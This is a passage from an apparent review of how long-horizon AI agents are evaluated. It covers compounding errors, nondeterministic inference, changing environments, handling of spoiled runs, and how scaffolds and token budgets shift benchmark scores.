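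Accuracy on individual turns also fell as the run continued, whereas pⁿ assumes it stays constant. To find out why, the researchers replaced the model's earlier answers with invented ones containing a chosen share of errors, then measured accuracy at turn 100. Even with an error-free history, accuracy was below its starting level, so length alone lowers accuracy, though only slightly in the largest models. Accuracy fell further as the share of errors rose, in large models as well as small ones. Models seem to make more mistakes after a history full of them because they are trained to continue text plausibly.

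Models that reason in writing before they answer didn't show this effect, even when every earlier answer was wrong. They could also complete far more steps in a single turn. GPT-5 could add up 2,176 numbers with at least 80% accuracy, while Claude Sonnet 4 could add up 432. The pⁿ model implies error rates of roughly one in 9,800 steps for GPT-5 and one in 1,900 for Claude Sonnet 4. Telling them apart with single-step questions would take well over ten thousand questions, but the longer task separated them easily.

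Those are 2025 models, and the task is artificial. Serval (2026), in *Context Injection and Long-Horizon Reliability*, shows that different abilities also decline differently within one run, which a single per-step accuracy would hide. Qwen3-8B, a small model with written reasoning switched off, worked through a 400-step ledger in which it had to process each record, keep a count and spot duplicates. Its error rate for duplicates rose about sixfold after step 200, partly because later duplicates lay further back. The count never went wrong in 8,000 steps. But when Serval put irrelevant text before each record, the count went wrong in all 20 runs, while processing of the current record barely changed. The count usually stayed wrong after the first error, but in a follow-up test, repeated reminders of the true value corrected it within two steps.

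Newer models still score lower on longer sequences. *ExeWorldBench* (2026), which tests whether models can write code for working 3D worlds, grouped its results by the number of stages that had to run correctly. At 13 stages, GPT-6 Astra and Anthropic's Fable 5.1, both running in Claude Code, scored about a fifth of what they had on short sequences. GPT-6 Astra in OpenAI's Codex CLI fell least. These drops could be ordinary compounding, since each added stage is another chance to fail even if it is no harder than it would be on its own.

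### Comparing a long run with its own parts

*Benchmarking the Residual* (Peng, Lyu and colleagues, 2026) proposes a way to test whether a long run makes each step harder or only adds more steps. Suppose an agent makes each of four repairs 80% of the time when it starts from a clean copy of the code. If the repairs are no harder in one long run, the agent should complete all four in 0.8⁴, or 41%, of runs. If it completes all four in only 10%, something about the long run made the repairs harder. Peng and colleagues measure the gap as ln(expected/observed), here about 1.41, and call it the horizon residual. A negative value would mean that the agent did better than expected from its success rates on the separate repairs, perhaps by catching earlier errors.

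Peng and colleagues cite two benchmarks that nearly make this comparison. ChainSWE has 100 chains of bugs from 54 software projects. Agents fixed 58.9% of bugs when they started each one from correct code, and 36.5% when they inherited their own earlier changes. Compounding can't explain that drop, because the figures are averages per bug, not rates for finishing a chain. In ChainSWE's baseline setting, nearly half of the failures on later bugs (318 of 663) were on bugs that the same systems had solved from correct code. On SWE-Milestone, agents scored about 80% or more on separate milestones but at most 38% when working continuously. These two scores can't be compared directly, because nobody has multiplied the separate milestone scores together to see what compounding predicts.

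Without such a baseline, the result of a long run is hard to interpret. *Multi-step SWE* (Zeng, Liu and Lin, 2026) tested nine frontier models on 69 programming projects of 5 to 15 steps, each step a request with a time limit of two to four hours. For example, an agent might build an interpreter for the programming language Lua 5.1 and then upgrade it, version by version, to 5.5, always working from its own code. The strongest model, Claude Opus 5.5, passed every step in 18.5% of runs, and 38 of the projects were not completed by any model. The average project has about eight steps, and an agent that passed each one independently 81% of the time would also finish about 18.5% of eight-step projects. Every step has a reference solution, so evaluators could measure how much of the difficulty comes from the agents' own earlier work by starting them from clean code at each step.

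One weakness of this method is that the clean starting state comes from a reference solution, which an agent that chose a different, equally good design would never have reached. Resetting the code also often resets the conversation, and may reveal which subgoal comes next. Peng and colleagues therefore want evaluators to declare in advance what a reset changes, and to treat a gap as a reason for further experiments, such as clearing the context while leaving the files unchanged.

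### Ten models at four lengths

*Beyond pass@1* (Khanal, Tao and Zhou, 2026), the largest study of duration among these works, compares different tasks, sorted into four groups by estimated human time. It tested ten open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download, on 396 tasks. Each group had 33 software, 33 web-research and 33 document-processing tasks. Every model was meant to try every task three times in each of two scaffolds, and the study completed 23,392 runs. One scaffold added a memory notepad, which never helped on the longer tasks.

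In the basic scaffold, average success fell from 76.3% on the shortest tasks to 59.8%, then 50.5%, and came to 52.1% on the longest. The subjects differed sharply. These are average scores with partial credit, where 1 means that the agent completed every subtask:

| | Up to 5 min | 5–30 min | 30–120 min | 2 hours or more |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Software | 0.90 | 0.59 | 0.57 | 0.44 |
| Web research | 0.80 | 0.72 | 0.59 | 0.63 |
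| Document processing | 0.74 | 0.69 | 0.66 | 0.71 |

Each group in the study contains different tasks, so the study did not vary length separately from difficulty. Khanal and colleagues report that document tasks that take a person 45 to 60 minutes may need only four to eight tool calls, compared with 15 to 25 for software tasks of the same human length. The long document tasks were therefore often short for the agent, and the results do not show that agents can process documents indefinitely without a decline in performance. A cleaner design changes the number of required steps while keeping the kind of task fixed, as *The Long-Horizon Task Mirage?* (2026) does to see how the mix of failures shifts.

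Khanal and colleagues also say that success falls faster than it would if errors were independent, but most of their results don't support this. Their main example is Qwen3 30B, which passed 75.8% of the shortest tasks. They treat the 30-to-120-minute tasks as four times as long, so they predict a success rate of 0.758⁴, or 33%, and the model passed 22.2%. Under the same rule, though, eight of the ten models did better than predicted. Mistral 24B, for instance, passed 62.6% of the longer tasks against a prediction of 30%. The factor of four is also arbitrary, because the longer tasks take people at least six times as long as the shortest ones, and usually much more. And raising an average to the fourth power exaggerates the expected decline when some tasks are easy and others hopeless, the same effect that misled readers of METR's curves. The study shows that success drops on tasks that take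 people longer, especially in software, but it can't establish how much of the drop is due to length.

### Do the same models win on long tasks?

Someone choosing between models may not need to forecast their success rates on long tasks if the best model on short tasks is also the best on long ones.

Khanal and colleagues argue that scores on short tasks often don't predict performance on long ones. GLM-4.5 Air came first on the shortest tasks with 94.9% but fourth on the longest with 66.7%. Qwen3 30B narrowly led Llama 3.3 70B on the shortest tasks, 75.8% to 74.7%, but trailed it on the longest, 34.3% to 54.5%.

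The overall rankings agree more than these cases suggest. Across the ten models, the rank correlation between the shortest and longest groups is about 0.8, where 1 would mean an identical order. The same four models rank highest in both groups, and the same two rank lowest. On the shortest tasks, the top four were within two points of each other, with margins of error of four or five points, so GLM's first place there is little evidence that it was better than the other three. The short tasks separated strong models from weak ones but did not separate the strong ones from each other, which is the comparison buyers most need help with.

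Barry's analysis for METR worked best with a slope shared by all models, which gives some further support to stable rankings. If success falls by the same amount for every model each time task length doubles, the models' curves never cross, and whichever leads on short tasks leads at every length. Most of the apparent differences in slope may be noise, at least on METR's suite. However, Ord was puzzled that Claude Opus 4.5 had an excellent 50% horizon but only an average 80% horizon, so its rank depended on which horizon he used.

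Agent rankings shift whenever the tasks change, so some reordering would happen even if length had no effect. *Beyond Static Leaderboards* (2026) collects published rank correlations between six agent benchmarks, which range from 0.32 to 0.85. It also compares rankings on public and hidden tests, finding a correlation of 0.69 for planning and −0.13 for execution, though with only 13 systems the execution result is compatible with anything from −0.64 to 0.45. None of these comparisons isolates the effect of length. The correlation of 0.8 between five-minute and two-hour tasks is fairly high by comparison, but it comes from one research group's tasks, run in one scaffold, on ten models of widely differing ability. It would probably be lower among models of similar ability.

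## Environments that differ from one run to the next

A comparison between short and long runs, or between two agents, assumes that every run faces the same test. But an agent run relies on a model server, a container, outside services, software packages, websites and sometimes people, and any of these can change between runs or during one. In *The Token Not Taken*, Hydari and Iqbal (2026) sort these sources of variation into layers and ask what an evaluator can hold fixed in each. Layers further from the model are harder to control. For example, an evaluator can fix a random seed to repeat the same random draws, but a webpage the agent visits may still change.

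### Random words and rounding errors

A language model gives every possible next token a probability, and the software around it usually draws one at random. A setting called temperature controls how random the draw is. At temperature zero the software always takes the most probable token, so in theory the same input always produces the same output.

*On Randomness in Agentic Evals* (Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus, 2026) measured how much scores vary between identical runs of SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 bug-fixing tasks. It tested three models in two scaffolds at two temperatures and repeated the full set ten times for each combination, for a total of 60,000 task runs. The best and worst of the ten scores differed by 2.2 to 6.0 percentage points, depending on the configuration. Setting the temperature to zero didn't make the scores steadier, and in one scaffold it cut DeepSWE-preview's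 score from 31.4% to 20.4%. An evaluator who lowers the temperature to reduce randomness may therefore be testing a weaker agent than the one people use.

Much of the variation that remains at temperature zero comes from rounding. Computers store numbers with limited precision, so a sum can depend on the order of addition. Servers process many users' requests together, and the size of the batch, which depends on how busy the server is, affects that order. Thinking Machines' *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* identifies this as the main reason hosted models give varying answers. The company asked a Qwen model 1,000 times, at temperature zero, to talk about Richard Feynman, and got 80 different responses. All 1,000 were identical for the first 102 tokens, after which 992 gave his birthplace as "Queens, New York" and eight as "New York City".

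Longer outputs give rounding errors more chances to change a token. In *Give Me FP32 or Give Me Death?*, Yuan, Li and colleagues (2025) ran four small models at temperature zero on 12 combinations of chip type, number of chips and batch size. On problems from the 2024 AIME, a maths competition, one model that reasons at length had a standard deviation in accuracy of 9.15 percentage points across the 12 set-ups. For the two models that answer without long reasoning, the figure was below two points. But the AIME set has only 30 problems, so a few changed answers move the score a lot. On the larger MATH500 set, the same reasoning model varied by about one point.

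### How one word changes a run

In one of Bjarnason and colleagues' examples, an agent had to add a method to the Paginator class in the web framework Django. Two runs of the same agent at temperature zero began with the same 93 tokens. One then continued, "Let me search for the Paginator class", and the other, "Let me check the Django source code". The first run searched a single file and the second a whole directory, so the agent had different text in its context in each run from then on. In the first run, the agent inserted the method in the wrong place and broke the program, while in the second it read more of the code and fixed the bug.

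Bjarnason and colleagues found that pairs of runs typically diverge within the first 1% of their text, and they expect longer runs to amplify the difference. But their results show that many of these differences don't change whether a run succeeds. With the model Devstral-2 in the simpler scaffold, five runs would all succeed on 49% of tasks and all fail on another 24%, so they would have the same outcome on nearly three quarters of the tasks.

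A difference between runs matters when it changes a decision that later work depends on. In *How Consistent Are LLM Agents?*, Yagubyan (2026) had six models repeat each of 19 office tasks ten times, using simulated tools that always gave the same reply to the same request. Models often varied the wording of a search or the format of a date, but this had no clear relationship with success. Varying which tools they used, or the order they used them in, was associated with less success. In the more consistent half of the model–task combinations, 90% of runs were correct, compared with 61% in the other half. Most of these tasks took only a few tool calls, and the study did not measure whether such differences matter more or less over thousands of steps.

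### Memory limits, time limits and changing packages

Hardware differences can change scores as much as differences between models do. Anthropic's *Quantifying infrastructure noise in agentic coding evals* describes an experiment on Terminal-Bench 2.0, a benchmark in which an agent completes tasks by typing commands. Each task comes with a recommended amount of processor power and memory. Anthropic's system killed any container that exceeded this amount even for a moment, while the official leaderboard's system tolerated brief spikes. Anthropic's scores didn't match the leaderboard's, so its engineers ran the same Claude model on the same tasks under six settings, from strict enforcement to no limit.

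| Resource limit | Runs lost to infrastructure errors | Score compared with strict limit |
|---|---|---|
| Strict (1×) | 5.8% | — |
| Three times the recommendation | 2.1% | within noise |
| None | 0.5% | +6 points |

Up to three times the recommended amount, the extra resources mainly prevented crashes. Beyond that, errors fell by only another 1.6 points while the score rose by almost four, so the agent must have been solving tasks it couldn't solve before. The resource limit therefore determines which approach succeeds. On a statistics task, for example, some models begin by installing several large software libraries and, under tight limits, run out of memory before writing any of the solution, while others write the mathematics from scratch and need very little memory.

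The effect was smaller on SWE-bench, whose tasks need less memory. Raising memory to five times the baseline increased the score there by 1.54 points across 227 problems, each run ten times. Anthropic advises readers to doubt leaderboard gaps below three points unless they know the set-ups matched.

Time limits also make results depend on hardware, because a slow model server leaves the agent with fewer steps before the deadline. Anthropic's engineers noticed that pass rates changed with the time of day and suspect that busy servers were the cause, though they didn't measure it. Terminal-Bench 4.0 gives every task an eight-hour limit, which frontier models now rarely reach.

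Packages can change even when the evaluator has frozen the container. Version 2.1 of Terminal-Bench (2026) fixed 28 of its 89 tasks. Nine had broken because the agent or the tests fetched something from the internet that had since changed. Another eight provided too few resources for at least one valid solution. Claude Code with Opus 4.6 gained 12.1% from the revision, but changing packages account for only part of that gain because the release also corrected misleading instructions.

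Outside services can also change without producing an error. *DynamicMCPBench* (2026) repeated 246 recorded sequences of tool calls on live servers. When a completed call gave a new result, it was almost always because the data had changed, not because the tool had broken. A harness that checks only for crashes would miss such changes. Another 320 calls failed for reasons the researchers couldn't determine, so the share of broken tools might be as high as 26%.

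### Websites that change or refuse entry

Live websites vary by design. *Grounded Scaling* (2026) lists A/B tests, which show different visitors different versions of a site, along with personalised pages, request limits and anti-bot measures. Sites also change over the years. *WebForge* (2026) cites a check of Mind2Web, a set of web tasks, in which 12% of the sampled tasks expired within a year. At that rate, fewer than one task in a thousand would expire during a two-day run, so redesigns mostly damage comparisons between evaluations made months apart. Prices, stock levels and search results change much faster and can differ between the first and last hour of a run.

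Blocked access is a more immediate problem. In *How Benchmarks Mis-Score Computer-Use Agents*, Dong, Ma and colleagues (2026) examined 150 runs that five benchmarks had scored as failures. Seven (4.7%) had failed because the task was broken. Five of those seven were among the 23 runs from AssistantBench, which uses the open web. Agents there ran into search engines that didn't work and CAPTCHAs (puzzles meant to keep out bots). Desktop benchmarks can contain impossible tasks too. In one task, the agent had to report the battery level of a virtual machine that had no battery.

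The evaluator's location and reference answers can also affect results. *WebFovea* (2026) tested an agent on 100 live-web tasks, but 16 sites were unreachable from the researchers' network. For another 13 tasks, the reference answer no longer matched the site or defined the quantity differently.

Testing on a live site can make the site harder to use. *Back to Basics* (2026) reports that bot checks became more common as one address sent more requests, so the researchers ran at most one attempt per site at a time and waited two minutes between attempts. Repeated runs on a live site aren't fully independent, because earlier runs may cause later ones to face more checks. A single long run can also trigger more checks as it proceeds.

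### People who answer when they choose

Waiting for people can account for most of the cost of a long run. When Kapoor and colleagues had an agent publish an iPhone app, the trial cost about $1,000. The agent spent $25 of that on developing the app and 97.5% on repeatedly checking whether Apple's reviewers had reached a decision. If the reviewers had taken twice as long and the agent had kept checking at the same rate, the bill would have nearly doubled, even though the agent's ability was the same. With a fixed budget, a slow review could have caused the agent to fail the task.

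### What to do with spoiled runs

Suppose each hour of running has a 1% chance of a fault that spoils the run, such as a crashed container or a service that stops responding. If faults are independent, a run of t hours has no faults with probability 0.99ᵗ. Faults then spoil about 0.2% of 10-minute runs, 8% of eight-hour runs and 38% of 48-hour runs. Evaluators can ignore the problem for 10-minute tasks, but for 48-hour tasks they have to decide what to do with more than a third of the results.

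Counting every spoiled run as a failure understates the agent's ability. An agent that would pass half of its 48-hour runs in a sound environment would score 31%. Discarding spoiled runs seems fairer, and it gives the correct pass rate if all runs last equally long and faults are as likely in runs that would have passed as in runs that would have failed.

Runs seldom last equally long, and discarding those spoiled by faults biases the score when successes and failures differ in length. An agent might pass half its runs, finishing each in 10 hours, and fail the rest after 48 hours. About 90% of the successful runs would avoid faults, compared with 62% of the failures, so discarding spoiled runs would give a score of 59% instead of 50%. Restarting every spoiled run until one finishes cleanly would also give 59%, because the shorter, successful runs are more likely to avoid faults on each attempt.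 If the agent instead gave up on failures after 10 hours and needed 48 hours to succeed, the score would fall to 41%.

The agent can also cause the fault. Anthropic found that most of the tasks that crashed under its strictest limits would have failed anyway, because the agent hit the memory limit while pursuing an approach that wouldn't have worked. If an agent passes 50 runs out of 100 and crashes in six others that it would have failed anyway, discarding those six raises its score from 50% to 53%. This three-point error is as large as the leaderboard gaps that Anthropic tells readers to doubt.

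People tend to look for faults in runs that failed, which creates another bias. Suppose 20% of runs contain a fault that doesn't affect the result. If an evaluator reruns the failed runs that contain a fault but keeps the successful ones, an agent with a true success rate of 50% scores 55%.

Sometimes evaluators can't run every task. Epoch AI's *why benchmarking is hard* notes that infrastructure trouble limited OpenAI to 477 of the 500 SWE-bench Verified problems when it tested its models o3 and o4-mini. A score of 70% on 477 problems could be from 67% to 71% on all 500.

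On live websites, choosing which tasks to drop or rewrite can be quite subjective. *Emergence WebVoyager* (2026) reviews how groups handled outdated tasks in WebVoyager, a set of 643 tasks on live sites. The makers of the agent Browser Use excluded 55 tasks as "impossible", though many were only hard. The makers of Skyvern, another agent, changed a request for a five-star cookie recipe to accept 4.5 stars, which is much easier to find.

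*Back to Basics* used a more defensible rule for blocked sites. The researchers removed whole sites, never single attempts, and only when at least half of all attempts on a site ended with the agent reporting a block. They did not consider whether an agent had solved the task. This left 536 of WebVoyager's tasks, and the researchers warn that their scores aren't comparable with scores on the full set. Evaluators can handle faults during long runs similarly, by setting the rule beforehand, applying it to passes and failures alike, and publishing the score both with and without the spoiled runs.

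### Telling the agent's variation from the test's

Suppose an agent attempts the same task ten times in each of ten frozen copies of a web environment, each made on a different day, and passes 60 of the 100 runs. If it passes about six in every copy, the variation comes from the agent. If it passes all ten in five copies and two in each of the others, most of the variation comes from the environment. An evaluator who didn't repeat the task within each copy would see 60% in both cases.

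The two cases call for different remedies. With m copies chosen at random and k runs in each, the variance of the average score is

σ²(environment) / m + σ²(runs) / (m × k)

Extra runs in the same copies shrink only the second term. An evaluator who runs the agent a thousand times in a single copy will learn a great deal about that copy but very little about the others.

Running a second agent in the same ten copies shows whether differences between the copies distort the comparison of the two agents. A copy that is equally hard for both agents lowers both scores without changing the gap between them. If some copies suit one agent and some suit the other, the ranking depends on which copies the evaluator used. Anthropic's memory limits had this effect on the statistics task, where tight limits hurt only the models that installed large libraries.

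Generalizability theory, a branch of educational testing, splits the variation in scores among its sources. *Memory or a Clock?* (2026) applied it to agents that learn to solve small grid puzzles, treating training seeds, maps and repeated evaluations as separate sources. One common summary, a verdict on whether an agent had acquired the skill, turned out to be mostly evaluation noise. *Agent Evaluation Reliability* (Hardy, Azam and colleagues, 2026) applied the theory to 22 agent benchmarks, with scaffolds as the changing condition. Even infinitely many similar tasks would have improved the reliability of the model rankings by at most about 0.1 on a scale from 0 to 1, because adding tasks can't average out differences caused by the scaffold. The same is true of differences caused by the environment.

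A full crossed design is hard to carry out with 48-hour runs, but holding either the environment or the agent's actions fixed is often feasible. Yagubyan's simulated tools kept the environment fixed, so any variation had to come from the models and their servers. *DynamicMCPBench* replayed recorded actions, so any change in the results had to come from the tools.

In *Identical Runs, Different Results*, Ariño de la Rubia and Pafka (2026) similarly isolated the grading. They had six pairings of agent and model each try 52 times to improve the same program for predicting flight delays. They scored each resulting program by the probability that it ranks a late flight above one that left on time. Scores within a typical pairing had a standard deviation of 0.0107, larger than the gap of 0.0095 between the best and worst pairings' averages. Rerunning a finished program changed its score by only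 about 0.0002, so almost none of the spread came from scoring. But the models ran on outside servers that could change without notice, so no one outside the model service can tell how much of the spread came from the agent and how much from the service.

### What it costs to hold the world still

Evaluators who run their own models can remove the rounding differences. With Thinking Machines' modified server software, all 1,000 answers about Feynman were identical. In a speed test on a smaller model, the software increased the time to generate 1,000 texts from 26 seconds to 42. Evaluators of commercial models can't install such software, and a fixed seed is a poor substitute. *Learning POMDP World Models from Observations with Language-Model Priors* (2026) describes sending the same request to a provider 50 times with the same seed. The first three replies were three different programs, and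 only 18 of the 50 were exactly right.

A frozen container image loses little realism if the real task would also happen offline. Terminal-Bench's nine broken tasks show that much of the environment can still change if the agent has internet access. Self-contained copies of websites solve this, and *Where Did It Go Wrong?* (2026) provides ten simulated sites that respond identically whenever an agent takes the same actions. But *WebForge* points out that controlled sites usually lack popups, cookie notices and network delays, so agents look more robust on them than they are.

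Recorded network responses preserve real pages, but only those that someone captured, which becomes a serious limit in long runs. If a recording covers 99.9% of the requests that agents make, about 63% of runs with 1,000 requests will include at least one request that the recording lacks. *WebAnything* (Xie, Cai and colleagues, 2026) instead uses software to explore real sites and rebuild them as working copies that evaluators can reset. Each of the 244 copies can do only what the software discovered and reproduced.

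Freezing the environment also removes changes that would happen during the run. *ChurnBench* (2026) tests agents on company data that goes out of date, but it freezes the data during each run, deliberately giving up realism for exact repeatability. This seems reasonable for questions that take minutes. In a two-day job, though, noticing that a price or a colleague's file has changed since yesterday may be part of the work.

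Checkpoints reduce the damage from faults without changing the task. With the 1% hourly fault rate, restarting a 48-hour run from the beginning after each fault takes about 62 hours of running time on average. Resuming from hourly checkpoints takes just over 48, and it makes long runs nearly as likely to finish as short ones. The harness has to restore the files, the running programs and the model's conversation together, and it can't unsend an email or undo an order on a live site. *Causal Agent Replay* (2026) records every unpredictable input so researchers can rebuild the exact state at any step. With a hosted model, the agent may still act differently after that step, so the tool reports how often the replayed actions match the originals.

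Simulated users remove the need to wait for people to reply. A language model playing a customer answers within seconds at any hour, but its replies also vary randomly. The test also no longer shows whether an agent can wait sensibly or resume a job after three days without a reply. A fixed script gives the same replies in every run, but it can't respond to questions its author didn't expect.

Dated versions of a benchmark allow its environment to change while recording which version each agent was tested on. Terminal-Bench now numbers its releases so that the first digit changes when everyone must rerun their agents, the second when regrading old runs is enough, and the third when old scores remain valid. A change to the resource limits requires a rerun. This system keeps scores comparable without making the tests less realistic, but for a benchmark of multi-day tasks, each change to the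 first digit means paying for every run again.

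## Scaffolds, tools and token budgets

An evaluator who has frozen the environment still has to choose a scaffold and decide how long the agent may run. Both choices move the score, and they can change which model comes first. In June 2026 the Terminal-Bench leaderboard listed two models in two scaffolds each, the one their developer sells and the shared, open-source Terminus 2:

| | Developer's own scaffold | Terminus 2 |
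|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 83.4% (Codex CLI) | 78.2% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 83.1% (Claude Code) | 80.4% |

GPT-5.5 scores slightly higher than the other model in the left column and two points lower in the right. The margins of error are about two points, so neither lead is reliable. But GPT-5.5's own score differs by five points between the columns, more than the gap between the two models in either one. The 83.4% is the score for GPT-5.5 run in Codex CLI under that benchmark's limits.

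### Tools

An agent's tools determine what text reaches the model. Curation Labs, a small research group, asked Codex and Claude Code to find every passage of one Wikipedia article scattered among 5,164 files. Codex's search command printed the matching lines. Claude Code's listed only the names of matching files, which the agent then opened one at a time. Codex took in about five times as much text per call, and Claude Code made about four times as many calls. The models differed too, so the tools may not explain all of the difference. Over a long run, such tool behavior uses many tokens because the model keeps rereading what its tools returned.

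In SWE-Marathon, Desai and colleagues found that 8–13% of tool calls returned an error, depending on the scaffold. At that rate, an agent that makes 2,000 calls has to recover from 160 to 260 errors. Kirgis and colleagues cite evaluations in which tool errors accounted for more than half of the failed tasks, and others in which supplying a missing tool raised performance by more than 10%. In another case, a benchmark's instruction to abstain conflicted with the scaffold's prompt and lowered accuracy. These are all forms of under-elicitation, in which the evaluator's set-up fails to bring out an ability the model has.

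### When the history no longer fits

The models in these tests can process between about 200,000 and a million tokens at once, and a long run can exceed that limit. The scaffold then has to drop or shorten the history. *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (McFadyen, Jorgensen et al., 2026), a study from the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI), used a common method called compaction. Whenever the history passed 130,000 tokens, the model wrote a summary that replaced the earlier turns. If the summary leaves out why the agent rejected a design, the agent may try that design again.

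In SWE-Marathon, none of the 71 scored Terminus 2 runs that used the summariser passed, compared with 8.9% of those that didn't. At that rate, about six of the 71 would have passed, and the chance of none passing would be roughly 0.1%, so the gap probably isn't due to chance. It may well be due to selection, because runs that fill up their context tend to be on harder tasks or already going badly. Measuring the effect of summarising would require running the same tasks with different summarising rules. AISI's cyber agents, which also used compaction, kept solving new tasks up to 50 million tokens, so summarising doesn't by itself prevent success.

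Stored notes are meant to keep what a summary would lose, but the notepad that Khanal and colleagues tested helped none of their ten models on tasks of 30 minutes or more. Compared with the plain loop, the average partial-credit score, out of 1, fell by 0.14 for Kimi K2.5, 0.13 for Mistral 24B, 0.08 for Qwen3 30B and 0.06 for Mistral Nemo. The other six models lost 0.03 or less. (The paper counts two of those six as harmed and four as unaffected, although the losses are about the same size.)

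Both scaffolds limited each run to 70 steps and 120,000 input tokens. Writing a note used up a step, and the scaffold pasted all the notes into the prompt on every turn, so the notepad left less room for the work. Notes are meant for runs that outgrow the context window, which could hardly happen under these limits. The median SWE-Marathon run used about 60 times as many tokens. The result is a good reason not to add a notepad when the whole history still fits in the context window, but it provides little evidence about runs that last more than a day.

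### Planners and sub-agents

Some scaffolds divide the work among several copies of a model. In Claude Code, the main agent can start sub-agents to search a codebase or plan the next steps. Before each action in METR's Triframe scaffold, an advisor suggests a strategy, several copies propose actions, other copies rate them, and the scaffold executes the top-rated one. A scaffold can also divide the work among different models. The maintainers of SWE-rebench, a coding leaderboard, suspect that Claude Code's ranking suffered because it hands some actions to the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5. A score labelled "Claude Opus 4.5" may therefore partly reflect Haiku's performance.

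*Scaffold Effects on GAIA* (Starace, 2026) compared three scaffolds on five models, using web-browsing and file-reading questions that are much shorter than SWE-Marathon's tasks. One scaffold was a plain loop called ReAct. Another made the model write a complete plan before using any tools. The third had a planner, an actor and a rater. On the harder questions, the choice of scaffold changed Claude Opus 4.7's accuracy by 28 percentage points, but GPT-5.5's by only six.

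A software defect spoiled many of Opus's runs in the two planning scaffolds, and counting those runs as failures reduces the gap from 28 points to 14. ReAct, the scaffold that fell behind, also used a different web tool from the other two, so the gap mixes the effect of planning with the effect of the tool. On the harder questions, the strongest Claude model gained the most from planning, although Starace had predicted that stronger models would depend less on their scaffold.

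### Checking the work and stopping

Desai and colleagues diagnosed 526 failed runs and found a weakness in the agent's own testing in 524 of them. In one of these, an agent building a WebAssembly interpreter wrote its own test loop, saw 34,212 passes and no failures, and submitted. It scored zero because the official tests also included faulty programs that the interpreter should have rejected but the agent's loop let through.

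A scaffold can let an agent resubmit its answer. McFadyen and colleagues allowed up to 999 submissions per run and compared telling the agent only that its answer had been saved with telling it whether the answer was correct. On SWE-Bench Pro, a set of software-repair tasks, resubmitting raised success by 12.7 points without correctness feedback and 16.0 points with it. On Humanity's Last Exam, a set of expert-level questions, the gains were 9.3 and 25.2 points. Correctness feedback is realistic for tasks like hacking, where the attacker can see whether a break-in worked, but not for writing an analytical report, where no one can tell the analyst that the conclusion is right.

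The study gave credit if any submission was correct, even one that the agent later replaced. This makes little difference on SWE-Bench Pro, because agents tended to keep a correct answer once they had it. But on HealthBench, a test of medical conversations, they often went on to submit something worse, so a user who receives only the final answer would get a worse answer than the score suggests.

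Runs can fail because agents stop too early or because they don't stop. Among the failures that Desai and colleagues diagnosed, 8% came mainly from agents quitting before the work was complete and 31% from running out of time. One Terminus 2 run made the same tool call 877 times in a row. Khanal and colleagues ended any run that repeated a call three times within six steps, and McFadyen and colleagues ended runs after three submissions that amounted to the same answer. Such rules save money on stuck agents, but a loop detector built for ten-minute tasks could also end a two-day run that is working properly, since an agent waiting for an overnight training job might sensibly issue the same status command hundreds of times.

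### The same model in two scaffolds

SWE-Marathon ran four models both in their developers' products and in Terminus 2. Token use varied greatly with the scaffold. GPT-5.5's median run used 0.40 million tokens in Terminus 2 and 4.8 million in Codex, while Claude Opus 4.7's used 4.4 million in Terminus 2 and 21.9 million in Claude Code. The products also had their own prompts, tools and ways of summarising. GPT-5.5's context window differed too, at 400,000 tokens in Codex and a million in Terminus 2, so these runs don't show which of the differences mattered.

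Agents also repeated themselves more in Terminus 2, where 32% of tool calls across all its models exactly matched an earlier call, compared with 4% in Claude Code. Some repetition is legitimate, such as rerunning a test after a fix. Terminus 2 also ran several weaker models that Claude Code didn't, so we can't attribute the whole difference to the scaffold.

Agents that use more tokens don't necessarily score higher. *The Scaffold Effect in Coding Agents* found up to a 40-fold difference between scaffolds in tokens per solved task, while pass rates for the same model differed by no more than eight points. Each scaffold also had its own typical way of failing, which appeared with both models tested. For instance, OpenCode runs tended to idle until time ran out.

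METR's *Measuring time horizon using Claude Code and Codex* (2026) tests whether commercial scaffolds lengthen the time horizons METR measures. METR ran Claude Opus 4.5 in Claude Code and in its own ReAct loop, and GPT-5 in Codex and in Triframe. When METR resampled the results, Claude Code beat ReAct in 50.7% of the samples, so the two were about even. Codex beat Triframe in 14.5%, so Triframe was probably a little better, though the difference wasn't statistically significant.

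METR gave Opus 8 million tokens and GPT-5 16 million, regardless of scaffold. Claude Code's results were still improving near its token limit, so METR tried again with 32 million, but the horizon barely changed. The commercial products may also have been at a disadvantage because people normally use them interactively. GPT-5 in Codex often ended a run by offering further help, although there was no user to respond. METR also thinks its adapted versions of the two products were rough, and that a prompt telling agents not to give up early might have helped moderately.

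The Center for AI Safety's *Evaluating AI Progress on SWE-Bench Pro* found that GPT models consistently scored higher in Codex than in Terminus 2, by 4% for GPT-5.4 and 25% for GPT-5. This is compatible with METR's finding that Codex did not beat Triframe, because the tasks differed and Terminus 2 is a simpler scaffold than Triframe. Terminus 2 gives the model little more than a command line, while Triframe has the model weigh several options before each action.

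### What one cut-off conceals

The same token budget affects scaffolds differently. A cap of 4 million tokens in SWE-Marathon would have cut off at least half of GPT-5.5's runs in Codex, where the median run used 4.8 million. In Terminus 2, at least half of the model's runs would have finished within a tenth of that cap.

Budgets matter most where agents can keep making progress. For AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks*, published in March 2026 with the security company Irregular, AISI gave agents up to 50 million tokens per attempt on private hacking tasks. Recent models made productive use of budgets 10 to 50 times larger than is typical. Each doubling of the budget added about the same number of percentage points to the success rate:

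S(B) = S(B₀) + c × log₂(B / B₀)

Here S(B) is the success rate with a budget of B tokens, B₀ is a starting budget, and c is the gain per doubling. In AISI's example, a model that succeeds 5% of the time at 2 million tokens might reach 30% at 50 million. That is 4.6 doublings, so c is about 5.4 points. The next 5.4 points would take another 50 million tokens per attempt, and the 5.4 after that another 100 million. The line has to flatten eventually, since the success rate can't exceed 100%.

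Agents solved about 8% of AISI's tasks only when the budget rose from 10 million to 50 million tokens. An evaluator who stopped at 10 million would have recorded those tasks as beyond the models' ability. The average run at the higher limit cost about $10, although running many tasks with repeats makes the whole evaluation expensive. *Measuring AI Agents’ Progress on Multi-Step Cyber Attack Scenarios*, another AISI study, tested agents on attacks against simulated networks and found gains of up to 59% between 10 million and 100 million tokens, with no plateau.

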